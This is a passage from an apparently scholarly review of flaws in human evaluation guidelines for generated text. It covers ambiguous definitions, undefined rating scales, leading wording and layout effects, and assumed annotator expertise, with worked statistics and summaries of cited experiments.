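
Averaged over the six rows, accuracy was 72% without examples, 78% with random examples and 89% with tags. It was 86% with untagged pictures of the ambiguous cases, so the choice of examples mattered even in the same format. The gains were largest where the requester wanted something unexpected and almost zero where workers' first guess was right.

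More annotators would not have solved the problem. With random examples (the second and third rows of the table), workers labelled only about 42% of the ambiguous images correctly, and the majority vote of all nine was wrong. The workers had largely agreed on a reading the requester did not intend. The test was harsh, since few people would guess that a wolf counts as a dog, but it shows how high agreement can conceal a gap in the instructions.

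Workers could also extend a ruling to similar cases. In the version where wolves counted as dogs, none of the examples was a stuffed toy, but workers learned that a robot dog did not count. Their accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% without examples to 100% with tags. But on another group of ambiguous images that no example covered, accuracy fell from 89% to 80%. With so few workers, the drop could be chance. It could also mean that people apply a ruling too broadly, in which case fixing the instructions for one edge case can cause errors in another.

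The experiment was small, and Pradhan and colleagues ran no significance tests. They also took some of the test images from the workers' own searches, which probably helped the method because the examples covered the same difficulties as the test. The method would have to change for generated text, since workers cannot search the web for a system's unpublished summaries. Researchers could instead give workers a sample of the outputs and ask which ones they cannot judge from the guideline alone.

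### When a language model fills the gap

Task definitions given to an LLM judge can have the same gaps as those given to human annotators, but the model can fill them without anyone noticing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this danger "ambiguity collapse", in which a model applies one of several legitimate readings of a term and presents the result as if there were no others. They give the example of a rubric that OpenAI used to have a model grade ChatGPT's answers for political bias. The judge has to produce a score even though the rubric relies on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people of different political traditions understand differently.

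If several human annotators read a guideline differently, they would often disagree in their ratings, prompting someone to check the guideline. A single model may apply the same reading to ten thousand texts, so its scores would be consistent but systematically wrong if that reading is not the intended one. Defining the terms helps with ambiguity, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the terms remain vague, which still leaves borderline cases to the model.

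Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not measure how often this happens. Their argument applies most clearly to a single judge, because different models do disagree. They cite a study by He and colleagues in which a panel of models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models, and disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of scenarios. Agreement among the models would not have reassured Gur-Arieh and colleagues, since models with similar training may share a reading that many people would reject. People can also share a wrong reading, as the nine workers who agreed on the wrong kind of dog did, so human disagreement was never a complete safeguard.

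Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation method that can reveal which reading of a policy a model has chosen. The model judges each case under several paraphrases of the policy. If its verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, who can then clarify it. The method requires few resources and would work equally well on an evaluation guideline before any human annotator sees it. But it depends on paraphrases that bring out the different readings. If every version keeps the phrase "the source", the model may take it to mean the input document each time, and the ambiguity will go unnoticed.

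## Unclear rating

An annotator can know what to judge and still not know which score to give. Suppose a guideline explains fluency well and asks for a score from 1 to 5, but doesn't explain what earns a 3 or a 4. Two annotators agree that a summary has one clumsy sentence and is otherwise well written. One gives it a 4 because it is nearly perfect, and the other gives it a 3 because one clumsy sentence is a lot in so short a text. Both have followed the guideline correctly, since it doesn't define either score.

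Ruan and colleagues use the term "unclear rating" for guidelines whose criteria lack a stated standard or whose scale points lack definitions. Annotators using such a guideline may reach the same judgement but record it as different numbers, whereas an ambiguous definition may lead them to judge different things. The two defects are hard to separate when a guideline gives only the name of a criterion, because annotators who see only the word "coherence" know neither what to look for nor what deserves a 4.

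Defining a scale fully is hard, as the proposed repair for "Rate the quality of the website" shows. The repaired version lists three things to consider (design, navigation and relevance of content) and labels 1 "very poor" and 5 "excellent". Under these instructions, a good site with one major flaw should get a 3 or 4, depending on the severity of the flaw, and a poor site with one saving grace should get a 2 or 3. This is much better than the original, but a 3 can still mean either kind of site. Read strictly, the category requires a definition of each point, so the repaired version is still defective.

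### Two annotators and ten summaries

Take two annotators who score the same ten summaries from 1 to 5.

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Annotator B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |

B scores every summary one point lower than A does, except the last, which A already gives the lowest score on the scale. They rank the summaries in almost the same order, and their scores have a correlation of 0.98, but they give the same score to only one summary in ten. Chance agreement is 0.19, so Cohen's kappa is (0.10 - 0.19) / (1 - 0.19), or about -0.11, which is slightly worse than chance. A weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size is 0.75.

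*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, mentions two possible reasons for low agreement: a poorly defined task, or texts that do not reliably differ. A and B clearly see the same differences, so the only fault is in the task's scale. A researcher who saw only the -0.11 might wrongly conclude that they were guessing.

The harm this does depends on which annotators rate which systems. If A rates one system and B rates another, two equally good systems will appear 0.9 points apart. In *SummEval*, the best and worst systems were only 1.29 points apart on fluency. If both annotators rate both systems, B's strictness lowers both averages and mostly cancels out. Van der Lee and colleagues found that every annotator saw every example in 83% of the 2018 papers that gave enough detail.

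### What researchers do with the numbers

Averaging scores assumes that the steps between them are equal. A system whose two summaries both score 3 has the same average as one whose two summaries score 2 and 4. But if annotators use 2 for "unusable", 3 for "acceptable" and 4 for "slightly better than acceptable", the first system is better.

Amidei, Piwek and Willis reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences for *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (2019). Rating or Likert scales appeared in 85 of them, most often with five points. In 68 of the 85, the researchers treated the steps between points as equal in size, and only three papers justified this. Strictly speaking, a Likert scale is a set of statements that people agree or disagree with, and researchers add up the responses into one score. Only one of the 37 papers with Likert scales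 used them that way.

For analysing ratings, Amidei and colleagues suggest the median, the most common score, or statistical models designed for ordered categories. They acknowledge research in which ordinary averages and tests worked well on such data, but also cite cases in which these methods produced false positives, missed real differences or distorted their size. Defining each score in words would let readers judge what a rise from 3 to 4 means, though it would not make the steps between scores equal.

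Definitions for every point on a rating scale are uncommon. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021) surveyed 45 papers that used crowdworkers to judge stories, puns and similar texts. Of the 24 that used a five-point scale, 19 labelled only the two ends.

The same paper tested this common design, with 1 labelled "lowest" and 5 labelled "highest". Three crowdworkers rated each of 200 short stories, with new workers for each run of the experiment. Workers who saw only human-written stories gave them an average of 3.71 for relevance to the prompt, while those who saw only stories by GPT-2, an early language model, gave an average of 3.44. When workers rated a human and a GPT-2 story side by side, the averages fell to 3.49 and 2.70. Workers apparently had no firm idea of what "highest" meant until they had something to compare.

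New workers also gave the same human-written stories different scores. Average likability was 3.37 on one day, 3.73 on another and 3.42 on a third. On the second day, the human stories scored lower for grammar than GPT-2's had. Carelessness was part of the reason. Excluding workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story raised the second day's average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33. Since no group had a fully defined scale, the experiment can't show how much of the variation came from the missing definitions.

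LLM judges have similar trouble with single texts. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated each response ten times without a reference answer. At least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score. Most responses look good in isolation, so the ratings also bunched near the top, and good responses often tied with better ones.

### Changing the format

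A researcher can give annotators one fixed reference point instead of defining every point on the scale. In magnitude estimation, annotators see a reference sentence with a preset score and rate other sentences in proportion to it. If the reference has a score of 100, a sentence that seems twice as good gets 200. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) combines magnitude estimation with ranking, so that annotators score competing outputs for the same input relative to one another.

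They compared their method with plain magnitude estimation and a six-point scale. Three crowdworkers rated each of 300 outputs, 100 from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences. In one setup, workers judged naturalness, quality and informativeness together. In the other, they judged each criterion in a separate task and did not see the input data when judging naturalness. The table gives the intra-class correlation, which measures consistency between raters, with 1 being perfect.

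| Criterion and setup | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, together | 0.07 | -0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness, separate | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Quality, together | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quality, separate | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness, together | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Informativeness, separate | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME was the most consistent method for every criterion when workers judged the criteria separately. But the highest consistency in the table was for informativeness on the six-point scale, when workers judged the criteria together. Workers can judge informativeness largely by checking whether the sentence contains the data, so they may need less help with the scale. For quality, separating the tasks raised the six-point scale's consistency from 0.02 to 0.41, a bigger gain than then switching to RankME. RankME also differs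 from the six-point scale in several ways, so the fixed reference score may not be what helped.

RankME was the only one of the three methods to separate all three systems on quality, although plain magnitude estimation did better on informativeness. Novikova and colleagues then discarded the sizes of the RankME scores and kept only whether each output had won, lost or tied. An algorithm that ranks competitors from such results put the systems in the same order as the full scores had on all three criteria, so the exact numbers weren't needed to rank these systems.

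The organisers of a shared task later used RankME to rank 20 systems and a baseline, as *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes. Crowdworkers compared five outputs at a time and could declare ties.

Other comparisons found little difference between formats. In *GENIE* (2021), annotators judged a question-answering model on different days with a two-point scale and a Likert scale, and the results were broadly stable with both. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Belz and Kow in which continuous and discrete scales produced similar results, though raters preferred the continuous ones.

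None of these experiments compared people's ratings of the same texts on an undefined scale and a fully defined one. The closest human evidence comes from Röttger and colleagues, who found that detailed guidelines, unlike a short definition, improved agreement on hate speech, but their annotators answered a yes-or-no question rather than using a rating scale.

A written standard can reduce a language model's agreement with human labels. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had models score the political leaning of texts, then converted the scores into three categories and compared them with human labels using macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each category equal weight. For every model and every scale, the scores matched the human labels less well when the prompt included a rubric. A clear rubric can still differ from the standard that the human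 annotators had in mind. Agreement also fell from 0.58 on a three-point scale to 0.48 on a 21-point scale, although the three-point scale had an advantage because its points correspond to the three categories.

### When several scores are defensible

A and B each had one score in mind for each summary, but sometimes a single annotator could defend several scores for the same summary. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise when a text lacks context or a criterion is incompletely defined. Most rating tasks force annotators to choose one answer, which hides the indeterminacy.

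Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. They might all be certain. Or 20 might be certain that it is toxic, while the other 80 find both answers reasonable and split evenly. The votes are the same, but 40 people reject the label "toxic" in the first case and nobody does in the second. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs to know which case it is.

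Guerdan and colleagues prove that the forced answers alone cannot settle this unless the task has an option for every combination of answers that a person might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "Maybe" option is enough if the guideline requires annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A five-point scale has 31 combinations. Allowing only neighbouring pairs such as "3 or 4" would add four options and amount to a scale with half points. A rule to give the lower score when in doubt would be simpler and raise agreement, but a 3 would then cover both clear 3s and cases where the annotator was unsure between 3 and 4.

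Researchers can instead ask annotators for every answer they find reasonable, without forcing them to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches for choosing an LLM judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. A judge chosen for its agreement with forced answers performed up to 31% worse than one chosen using the fuller answers.

That result rests partly on simulation. The human datasets contained only forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on the models' own behaviour, which varied widely (from 0.1 to 0.53 for fluency in *SummEval*). The losses would be smaller if people accepted both answers less often than assumed. Collecting both a forced answer and a list of every reasonable answer for only 100 items recovered most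 of the benefit, although the lists may take annotators more effort.

### A slider with a table of deductions

Giving annotators detailed instructions for a scale does not guarantee that a guideline escapes the label. *BiSECT* (2021), the paper by Kim and colleagues on rewriting sentences, had annotators compare a long sentence with a version that a system had split in two. They rated the result on a slider from 0 to 100, using these deductions:

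| Error | Mild | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, one sentence | 5-10 | 30 |
| Meaning, two sentences | 10-20 | 60-70 |
| Grammar, one sentence | 5-10 | 25 |
| Grammar, two sentences | 10-20 | 50-60 |

The table leaves some scores unclear. Two sentences with significant errors of both kinds lose 110 to 130 points on a 100-point scale. If one mistake breaks the grammar and changes the meaning, annotators might deduct 25, 30 or 55 points. *BiSECT* collected a single score because the two kinds of error were hard to tell apart, but annotators still had to distinguish them to use the table.

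The range for mild errors also lets stricter annotators deduct more for the same error. If a fifth of the outputs have one mild error, an annotator who always deducts 10 points will give an average score one point lower than an annotator who always deducts 5. The two best systems on one of the test sets were also one point apart, at 93.8 and 94.8. As with A and B, differences in strictness matter little if the same annotators rated both systems.

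The *BiSECT* guideline told annotators to give 10 to 20 points to texts containing random words. *BiSECT* reports that annotators scored such control texts below 20, and takes this as a sign of reliable ratings. The low scores show that annotators paid attention and followed that instruction, but they show little about how consistently annotators used the rest of the scale.

Even so, these annotators had a scoring example and a training video as well as the table. Ruan and colleagues do not explain the label themselves, but they endorse an older OpenAI model's answer that the guideline lacked "a detailed explanation of the rating aspects". That criticism is unfair, because most of the table's gaps concern unusual combinations of errors, which fit better under edge cases.

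### Whether a preference needs a standard

The translation example in the students' instructions has no numbers, and annotators only choose which of two translations of an article they prefer. Ruan and colleagues label this an unclear rating but not an ambiguous definition, because the task is clear. This is hard to reconcile with their giving both labels to the image-caption guideline, which partly explained what "better" meant.

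Taken literally, the category makes every plain preference task defective, even though such a task avoids the problem that A and B had. If A and B had compared the ten summaries in pairs, using the same judgements and allowing ties, they would have agreed on 43 of the 45 pairs. In the other two, A would have preferred one summary and B would have called a tie.

Letting annotators decide how much each quality matters can also be reasonable. Van der Lee and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about this. Some measure overall quality directly, because annotators often score separate criteria so similarly that they seem unable to tell them apart. Others, including Hastie and Belz, consider overall success too abstract to measure and prefer separate criteria, weighted by importance. But fixed weights can also be wrong, because once a text is fluent enough, more fluency may not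 make it more useful. Readers choosing between two translations weigh the qualities themselves, so giving annotators a definition of quality would make it harder to learn which translation readers would choose.

Annotators' unguided preferences are poor evidence of accuracy. If a smooth translation drops the word "not" and a clumsy one keeps it, annotators who do not check the article carefully may well prefer the smooth one. The translation guideline has this problem because it introduces the task as an evaluation of "machine translation quality" and then asks for a preference. This mismatch is a better reason to flag the guideline than its lack of a scale.

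Researchers could fix the unclear rating by asking annotators either which translation they would rather read or which one conveys the article's meaning more accurately. Annotators can answer either question without a score from 1 to 5, but they need a tie option. Otherwise, those who find the translations equally good would have to pick arbitrarily, and their votes would look like real preferences.

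## Unconscious bias in wording, order and examples

A guideline can explain its criteria and scale well and still favour one of the systems being tested. Ruan and colleagues call this "unconscious bias" when the author does not intend it. Their example question, which asks how much higher system A scores than system B, presupposes that A is better. The repaired version removes this assumption by having annotators score each system separately for user satisfaction, although "user satisfaction" would itself need a definition.

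"Unconscious bias" here means the bias of the guideline's author, though annotators have prejudices too. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) mentions research in which annotators mistook harmless banter for hate speech because they did not know how the speakers' community talks. Recruiting a more varied group of annotators can help prevent such mistakes, but it does not help with a leading question, because every annotator reads the same question.

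The same biased wording can come from carelessness or from an attempt to rig an evaluation, and the scores are equally wrong in both cases. Readers usually cannot tell which it was from the guideline. Steering annotators on purpose is not always dishonest. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers changed only the wording of a question to bring people's preferences closer to a chosen mathematical model. They printed every version and included a neutral one for comparison.

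### Three ways to lead an annotator

Ruan and colleagues took this category from *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020), an opinion paper that describes three ways instructions could favour a system. All of its examples from text evaluation are hypothetical, partly because real questions are hard to find. Schoch and colleagues sampled 81 papers from 2019 and 2020 with "generation" in the title. Of the 51 that included a human evaluation, only 8 (16%) reported the wording of the questions.

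The first example concerns framing, or how a question is worded. A researcher comparing sentence A, from a new model, with sentence B, from an older one, asks annotators, "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" A neutral version would ask how the two compare in fluency. Schoch and colleagues relate this to psychological research in which people preferred options described as gains to options described as losses. The connection is loose, since neither sentence is a gain or a loss. The simpler problem is that the question presupposes that A is more fluent. An annotator who finds B more fluent has to reject the question, and cannot do so if the answer scale starts at zero.

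Instructions can also reveal what the researcher hopes to find. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Suppose a new model that rewrites sentences in a formal style always ends them with a full stop, and the guideline states that sentences ending in a full stop are more formal than those ending in an exclamation mark. According to Schoch and colleagues, annotators will see what the researcher expects and may go along with it, especially if they are paid. Following the instruction favours the new model even if annotators do not guess the researcher's expectation. A careful definition of formality might well mention exclamation marks, but this instruction is biased because it picks out the one feature that the new model always gets right and ignores others, such as slang, on which an older model may do better.

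The last mechanism is anchoring, in which people judge later items by comparison with something they saw first. For example, a researcher who has spent months reading a model's output may choose examples of formal sentences for the guideline that resemble that output. Annotators then judge both the model and the system it is compared with against those examples. Nobody could find this fault by reading the guideline alone, because the examples look biased only next to the model's output. This may be one reason Ruan and colleagues' students found unconscious bias in so few real guidelines.

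Schoch and colleagues concede that their examples may look like deliberate cheating, but reply that researchers expect their own models to do well and know that reviewers tend to reject papers whose model is not the best. This explains why researchers might write leading instructions, but it does not show that such instructions change scores, or by how much. The evidence for that effect comes from experiments on related tasks.

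### Preferring the researcher's own system

In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how much people favour something they believe the interviewer made. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, all either university students or auto rickshaw drivers. Each man watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, and the interviewer mentioned that one phone used her new video player. He then said which video looked better, or that they looked the same.

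In the first experiment, the two videos were identical. Of 200 participants, 103 preferred the interviewer's, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Participants favored the interviewer's video by about 2.5 to 1 overall, and by 5 to 1 when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator.

In the second experiment, one video was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. The interviewer either claimed the worse video as hers or left out the phrases that linked her to a phone. Each row of the table covers 50 people.

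| Participants | Who claimed the worse video | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

A few words from the foreign interviewer changed the drivers' clear preference for the better video into a slight preference for the worse one. The final majority of 27 to 19 could be chance, but the increase from 4 to 27 drivers preferring the worse video could not. The students had more experience with such devices and a social status closer to the interviewer's, and their preferences changed much less.

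Participants also gave detailed reasons. One student, comparing two identical videos, praised the interviewer's for its better frame rate and reduced blur. Dell and colleagues conclude that most people really saw a difference and were not just being polite. If so, asking annotators to explain their choices would not expose this kind of bias, because the explanations would sound convincing.

The bias was largest with a foreign interviewer and a translator, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the interviewer's status from the effect of having a second person present. The bias is probably smaller for crowdworkers, who read instructions on a screen and never meet the researcher. Students who judge their own supervisor's system are in a position more like the drivers'.

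### Examples that people copy

The best evidence on examples concerns people who write data rather than rate it. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers wrote the items, mostly questions, after reading instructions that contained a handful of examples.

For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples, then searched for it in what the crowdworkers wrote. On average, 73% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected items shared the pattern. In one set of questions about how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", as did about 88% of the questions in the test set, although a question about duration can be phrased in many other ways.

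Some of this repetition comes from the task itself, because "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples.

| Task and pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of events: "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Working out who or what a text refers to: "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |

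The comparison is small, with ten participants who each wrote five questions per task, but it suggests that examples roughly doubled the frequency of the first pattern and quadrupled that of the second. The number of distinct patterns also fell, from ten to four in the first task and from nine to five in the second.

Raters who see examples of good summaries could favour summaries that resemble them. If every example has three short sentences, a system that writes one long sentence may lose marks for its style. Parmar and colleagues did not test this effect on raters, but their results are a reason to be cautious about adding examples to a guideline. Examples also resolve ambiguity, as Pradhan and colleagues found with their pictures of dogs. Having more examples is not enough if they are all alike. In several datasets with ten or more examples, the pattern was even more common in crowdworkers'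 responses than in the instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a varied pool.

### Order and layout

The arrangement of a guideline's questions can influence answers even when every sentence is neutral. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five versions of a task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. All the workers read the same definitions and judged tweets from the same set of 3,000 for hate speech and offensive language.

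| Arrangement | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

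The single screen produced the lowest figures for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. When workers labelled all their tweets for one quality and then went through them again for the other, they applied each label more often in the first round, possibly because of fatigue. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, the order of the questions had a larger effect. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second.

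Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed the five-version data and found that the variance of these percentages, with layout included, is 13 to 15 times what one would expect from sampling 3,000 tweets alone. A researcher who used one layout and reported only the sampling error would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty.

None of this shows which layout is biased, because nobody knows the correct share of hateful tweets. A layout, like a badly worded definition, distorts a comparison of systems only if it affects one system more than another. This could happen if the layout discourages annotators from ticking a second box and only one of the systems tends to make two kinds of error.

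Layout also affects language models, but differently from how it affects people. Reiter and colleagues gave the tweets to seven models in 12 task designs. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about six percentage points, but raised the share that models called offensive by almost three. Testing a guideline on a model is therefore a poor way to predict how the guideline's layout will affect people. Models were also sensitive to wording in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), where rephrasings meant to be equivalent shifted their labels by up to 28 percentage points.

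The order of the texts can also affect scores. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to rate texts as less subjective after seeing several highly subjective ones in a row. This is one person's impression, but it fits earlier studies of order effects in rating emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Each annotator saw the Estonian texts in a different random order, so such effects would mostly add random variation to the scores. If everyone had seen the same order, the same texts would have been scored too high or too low each time, creating a systematic error.

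### Labelling a text as human or AI

Some guidelines tell annotators which text a person wrote. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), crowdworkers compared human and AI texts without labels, with correct labels and with the labels swapped. They could not tell which text was human without labels, but when labels were shown, their choices shifted towards the text marked "Human Generated", even if an AI had written it.

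When authorship labels bias evaluators, part of the effect could come from the labels' connotations. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary passages, first used labels naming GPT-4 and the famous French writer Raymond Queneau as the authors. The bias was about as large with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

Other experiments found little or no effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read a story of about 200 words labelled as human-written, as AI-written or not at all. The label did not reliably change ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or whether people would recommend the story, but it did change how long they thought the story had taken to write. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also describes mixed results. In one study it covers, people rated advertisements written by ChatGPT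 above those written by human experts, and disclosing who wrote each one narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

The format may explain some of the disagreement. Todasco and Cesare's participants each judged a single story, whereas the crowdworkers who saw swapped labels chose between two texts. A label probably matters more when it is an obvious difference between two otherwise similar options. If so, label bias is greatest in pairwise comparisons and rankings, which often include a human reference alongside system outputs.

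Removing the labels may not be enough. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that annotators generally preferred human text when they could recognise it and tended to prefer machine text when they could not. On Russian news, the one annotator who identified every human text favoured human text, while two less accurate annotators favoured machine text. This may be loyalty to human writers, but people who are good at spotting machine text may also notice real faults in it. A guideline can at least leave out the statement that one of the texts is a human reference, which the repaired film-review guideline still includes.

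### Why the error is hard to notice

Most of these experiments concern related tasks. None gave some raters of generated text a leading question and others a neutral one, so the size of the effect in an ordinary evaluation is unknown. Even a modest effect would matter, because the usual checks would miss it.

Suppose annotators answer the question about sentences A and B with a number, positive if A is more fluent and negative if B is. The wording shifts every answer by b in A's favour, individual answers scatter with a spread (standard deviation) of s, and the researcher averages n independent answers. The average differs from the true value by b plus whatever scatter remains. Since the scatter is as likely to be positive as negative, the expected squared error is the sum of two parts:

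expected squared error = b² + s²/n

Only the second part depends on n. If b is 0.3 and s is 1, the typical random error is 0.1 with a hundred answers and 0.01 with ten thousand, while the shift stays at 0.3. Collecting a hundred times as many answers therefore reduces the expected squared error only from 0.10 to 0.09. In this example, the systematic part of the error is larger than the random part from 12 answers onward.

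Collecting more answers also makes the wrong result look more certain. With a hundred answers, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 either side of the average and contains the true value only about 15% of the time. With ten thousand, it extends 0.02 either side and almost never contains the true value. If B were really better by 0.1, the larger study would show A better by 0.2, with a margin of error of only 0.02.

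Agreement between annotators can be equally misleading. Ruan and colleagues report that agreement in published studies generally falls as the number of defects rises, but a leading instruction can raise it. Without guidance, two annotators who see no difference in formality between the two systems' sentences choose at random and agree half the time. If a guideline that praises full stops leads each of them, independently, to pick the sentence with the full stop in 80% of pairs, their agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

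Cohen's kappa does not reliably correct for this. If the researcher records which system each annotator chose, chance agreement is also 68% and kappa is 0. If the sentences appear in random positions and the researcher records "left" or "right", chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.36, which indicates modest agreement even though the annotators are no better at judging formality.

Varying an instruction's wording can reveal a bias that repeating the same wording would not. For example, a researcher could ask half of the annotators how much more fluent A is than B, and the other half how much more fluent B is than A. If the wording has no effect, the two groups will give the same answer with opposite signs. If it pushes both groups equally towards the sentence named first, the researcher can correct for this by reversing the sign of the second group's result and averaging it with the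 first group's. Half the difference between the two results, after the sign is reversed, estimates the size of the push, b.

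## Assumed prior knowledge

Ruan and colleagues use the label "prior knowledge" for guidelines that assume familiarity with a subject, tool or principle that annotators may not know. Such guidelines can be neutrally worded and still be unclear to annotators who lack that knowledge.

Whether a guideline has this defect depends on who reads it. Suppose a guideline tells annotators to flag any summary that confuses relative risk with absolute risk, but doesn't explain the difference. If a drug lowers the share of patients who have a stroke from 2% to 1%, the relative risk falls by half but the absolute risk falls by only one percentage point. The instruction is defective for the many crowdworkers who don't know this distinction, but it is sound for epidemiologists, who do know it and would waste time reading an explanation.

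Whether a guideline assumes prior knowledge depends on who is expected to read it. According to the official explanation, the guideline in the students' worked example about comparing two translations assumes no prior knowledge, because the annotators can be expected to read both languages. Most people can't, so the guideline is sound only for the bilingual annotators whom Ruan and colleagues had in mind.

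The students often had to guess who the original annotators were. Of the 45 papers that *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* surveyed, for instance, 32 did not report what qualifications their crowdworkers needed. The students' own knowledge must also have affected the count, since someone who has studied statistics may not notice that a guideline assumes it. The 49 real guidelines they labelled for prior knowledge may therefore include some that suited the original annotators and leave out some that confused them.

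### Words, tools and judgement

Annotators may not know the terms a guideline uses, how to use the annotation tool, or enough about the texts to judge them at all. This category covers all three problems, but each needs a different fix.

Vocabulary is usually the easiest prior knowledge to supply. Another worked example for the students uses the terms "statistical significance thresholds" and "probability distributions" without explaining them. Explaining each term in a sentence or two, or using plainer words, would help most readers.

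For a tool such as Doccano, a demonstration is more useful than a definition. An annotator who misunderstands the interface may record a judgement they did not make, for example by entering the best summary's rank in the wrong column. A few practice items make such mistakes fairly easy to catch.

Missing expertise is harder to detect. An annotator may understand every word of the question "Does this summary overstate the results of the trial?" but be unable to answer it without knowing what a trial of that size and design can show. They can still enter a score, and an auditor can't tell from the score alone that it was a guess.

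### Judging object-oriented code

Ruan and colleagues' main example is the instruction to evaluate "the use of object-oriented programming (OOP) principles in the code". Object-oriented programs are built from objects, which combine data with the operations that act on it. The repaired version names four principles (encapsulation, inheritance, polymorphism and abstraction), defines each in a sentence or two, and links to a web page for annotators who do not know them.

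The definitions would help a programmer who has used these ideas without learning their names. Every annotator also learns from them which four principles to look for. But they would not help someone who cannot read code, and some introduce more jargon. The definition of polymorphism, for example, includes "a parent type can point to an instance of its subtype", which is clear only to readers who already know what types and instances are.

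Even an annotator who understands the definitions may judge the code badly. Encapsulation, in the repaired guideline, means that an object's properties are hidden and that other code must change them through the object's methods. Suppose a program hides the balance of a bank account but provides a method that sets it to any number. The program satisfies the definition, but other code can still set the balance to minus a million. An experienced programmer would mark it down, because hiding the balance is meant to prevent such changes. The same programmer would not penalise a ten-line file-renaming script for using none of the four principles, since it doesn't need them. A novice with the definitions could easily get both cases wrong.

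The repair therefore gives annotators the terms but only a small part of the judgement. Researchers who need the rest of that judgement could recruit people who have written and reviewed object-oriented code, and test them on a few programs with known faults. They could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether any code outside the account can give it a negative balance. More annotators could answer that question, but their answers would measure one property of the program rather than the quality of its design.

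Ruan and colleagues advise authors to make a guideline easy to understand "even for non-expert annotators". This is good advice about vocabulary, tools and procedure, because experts lose little by reading a plain explanation. The risk is that authors take it to mean that anyone who understands the guideline can do the task. If a task needs expertise, the guideline should be readable by anyone but should also specify who is qualified to do it.

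Expert annotators need definitions too. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of an earlier study in which annotators ranked three explanations of a fact-checking verdict by "coverage", meaning that an explanation includes all the important points. The original annotators were colleagues of the researchers and had experience of fact-checking tasks. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26. The repeat study used three doctoral students with similar experience, and alpha was 0.35, which is still low. The instructions did not explain how to decide which points were important, and the annotators' shared background evidently was not enough for them to agree on this. The three sources of explanations were nevertheless in the same order by average rank in both studies.

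### What untrained evaluators notice

Gadiraju and colleagues found that many crowdworkers go ahead with tasks they consider unclear. Two studies from 2021 show what annotators may rely on when they lack the knowledge to judge a text. Both used models that are long outdated, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the annotators' behaviour is still relevant.

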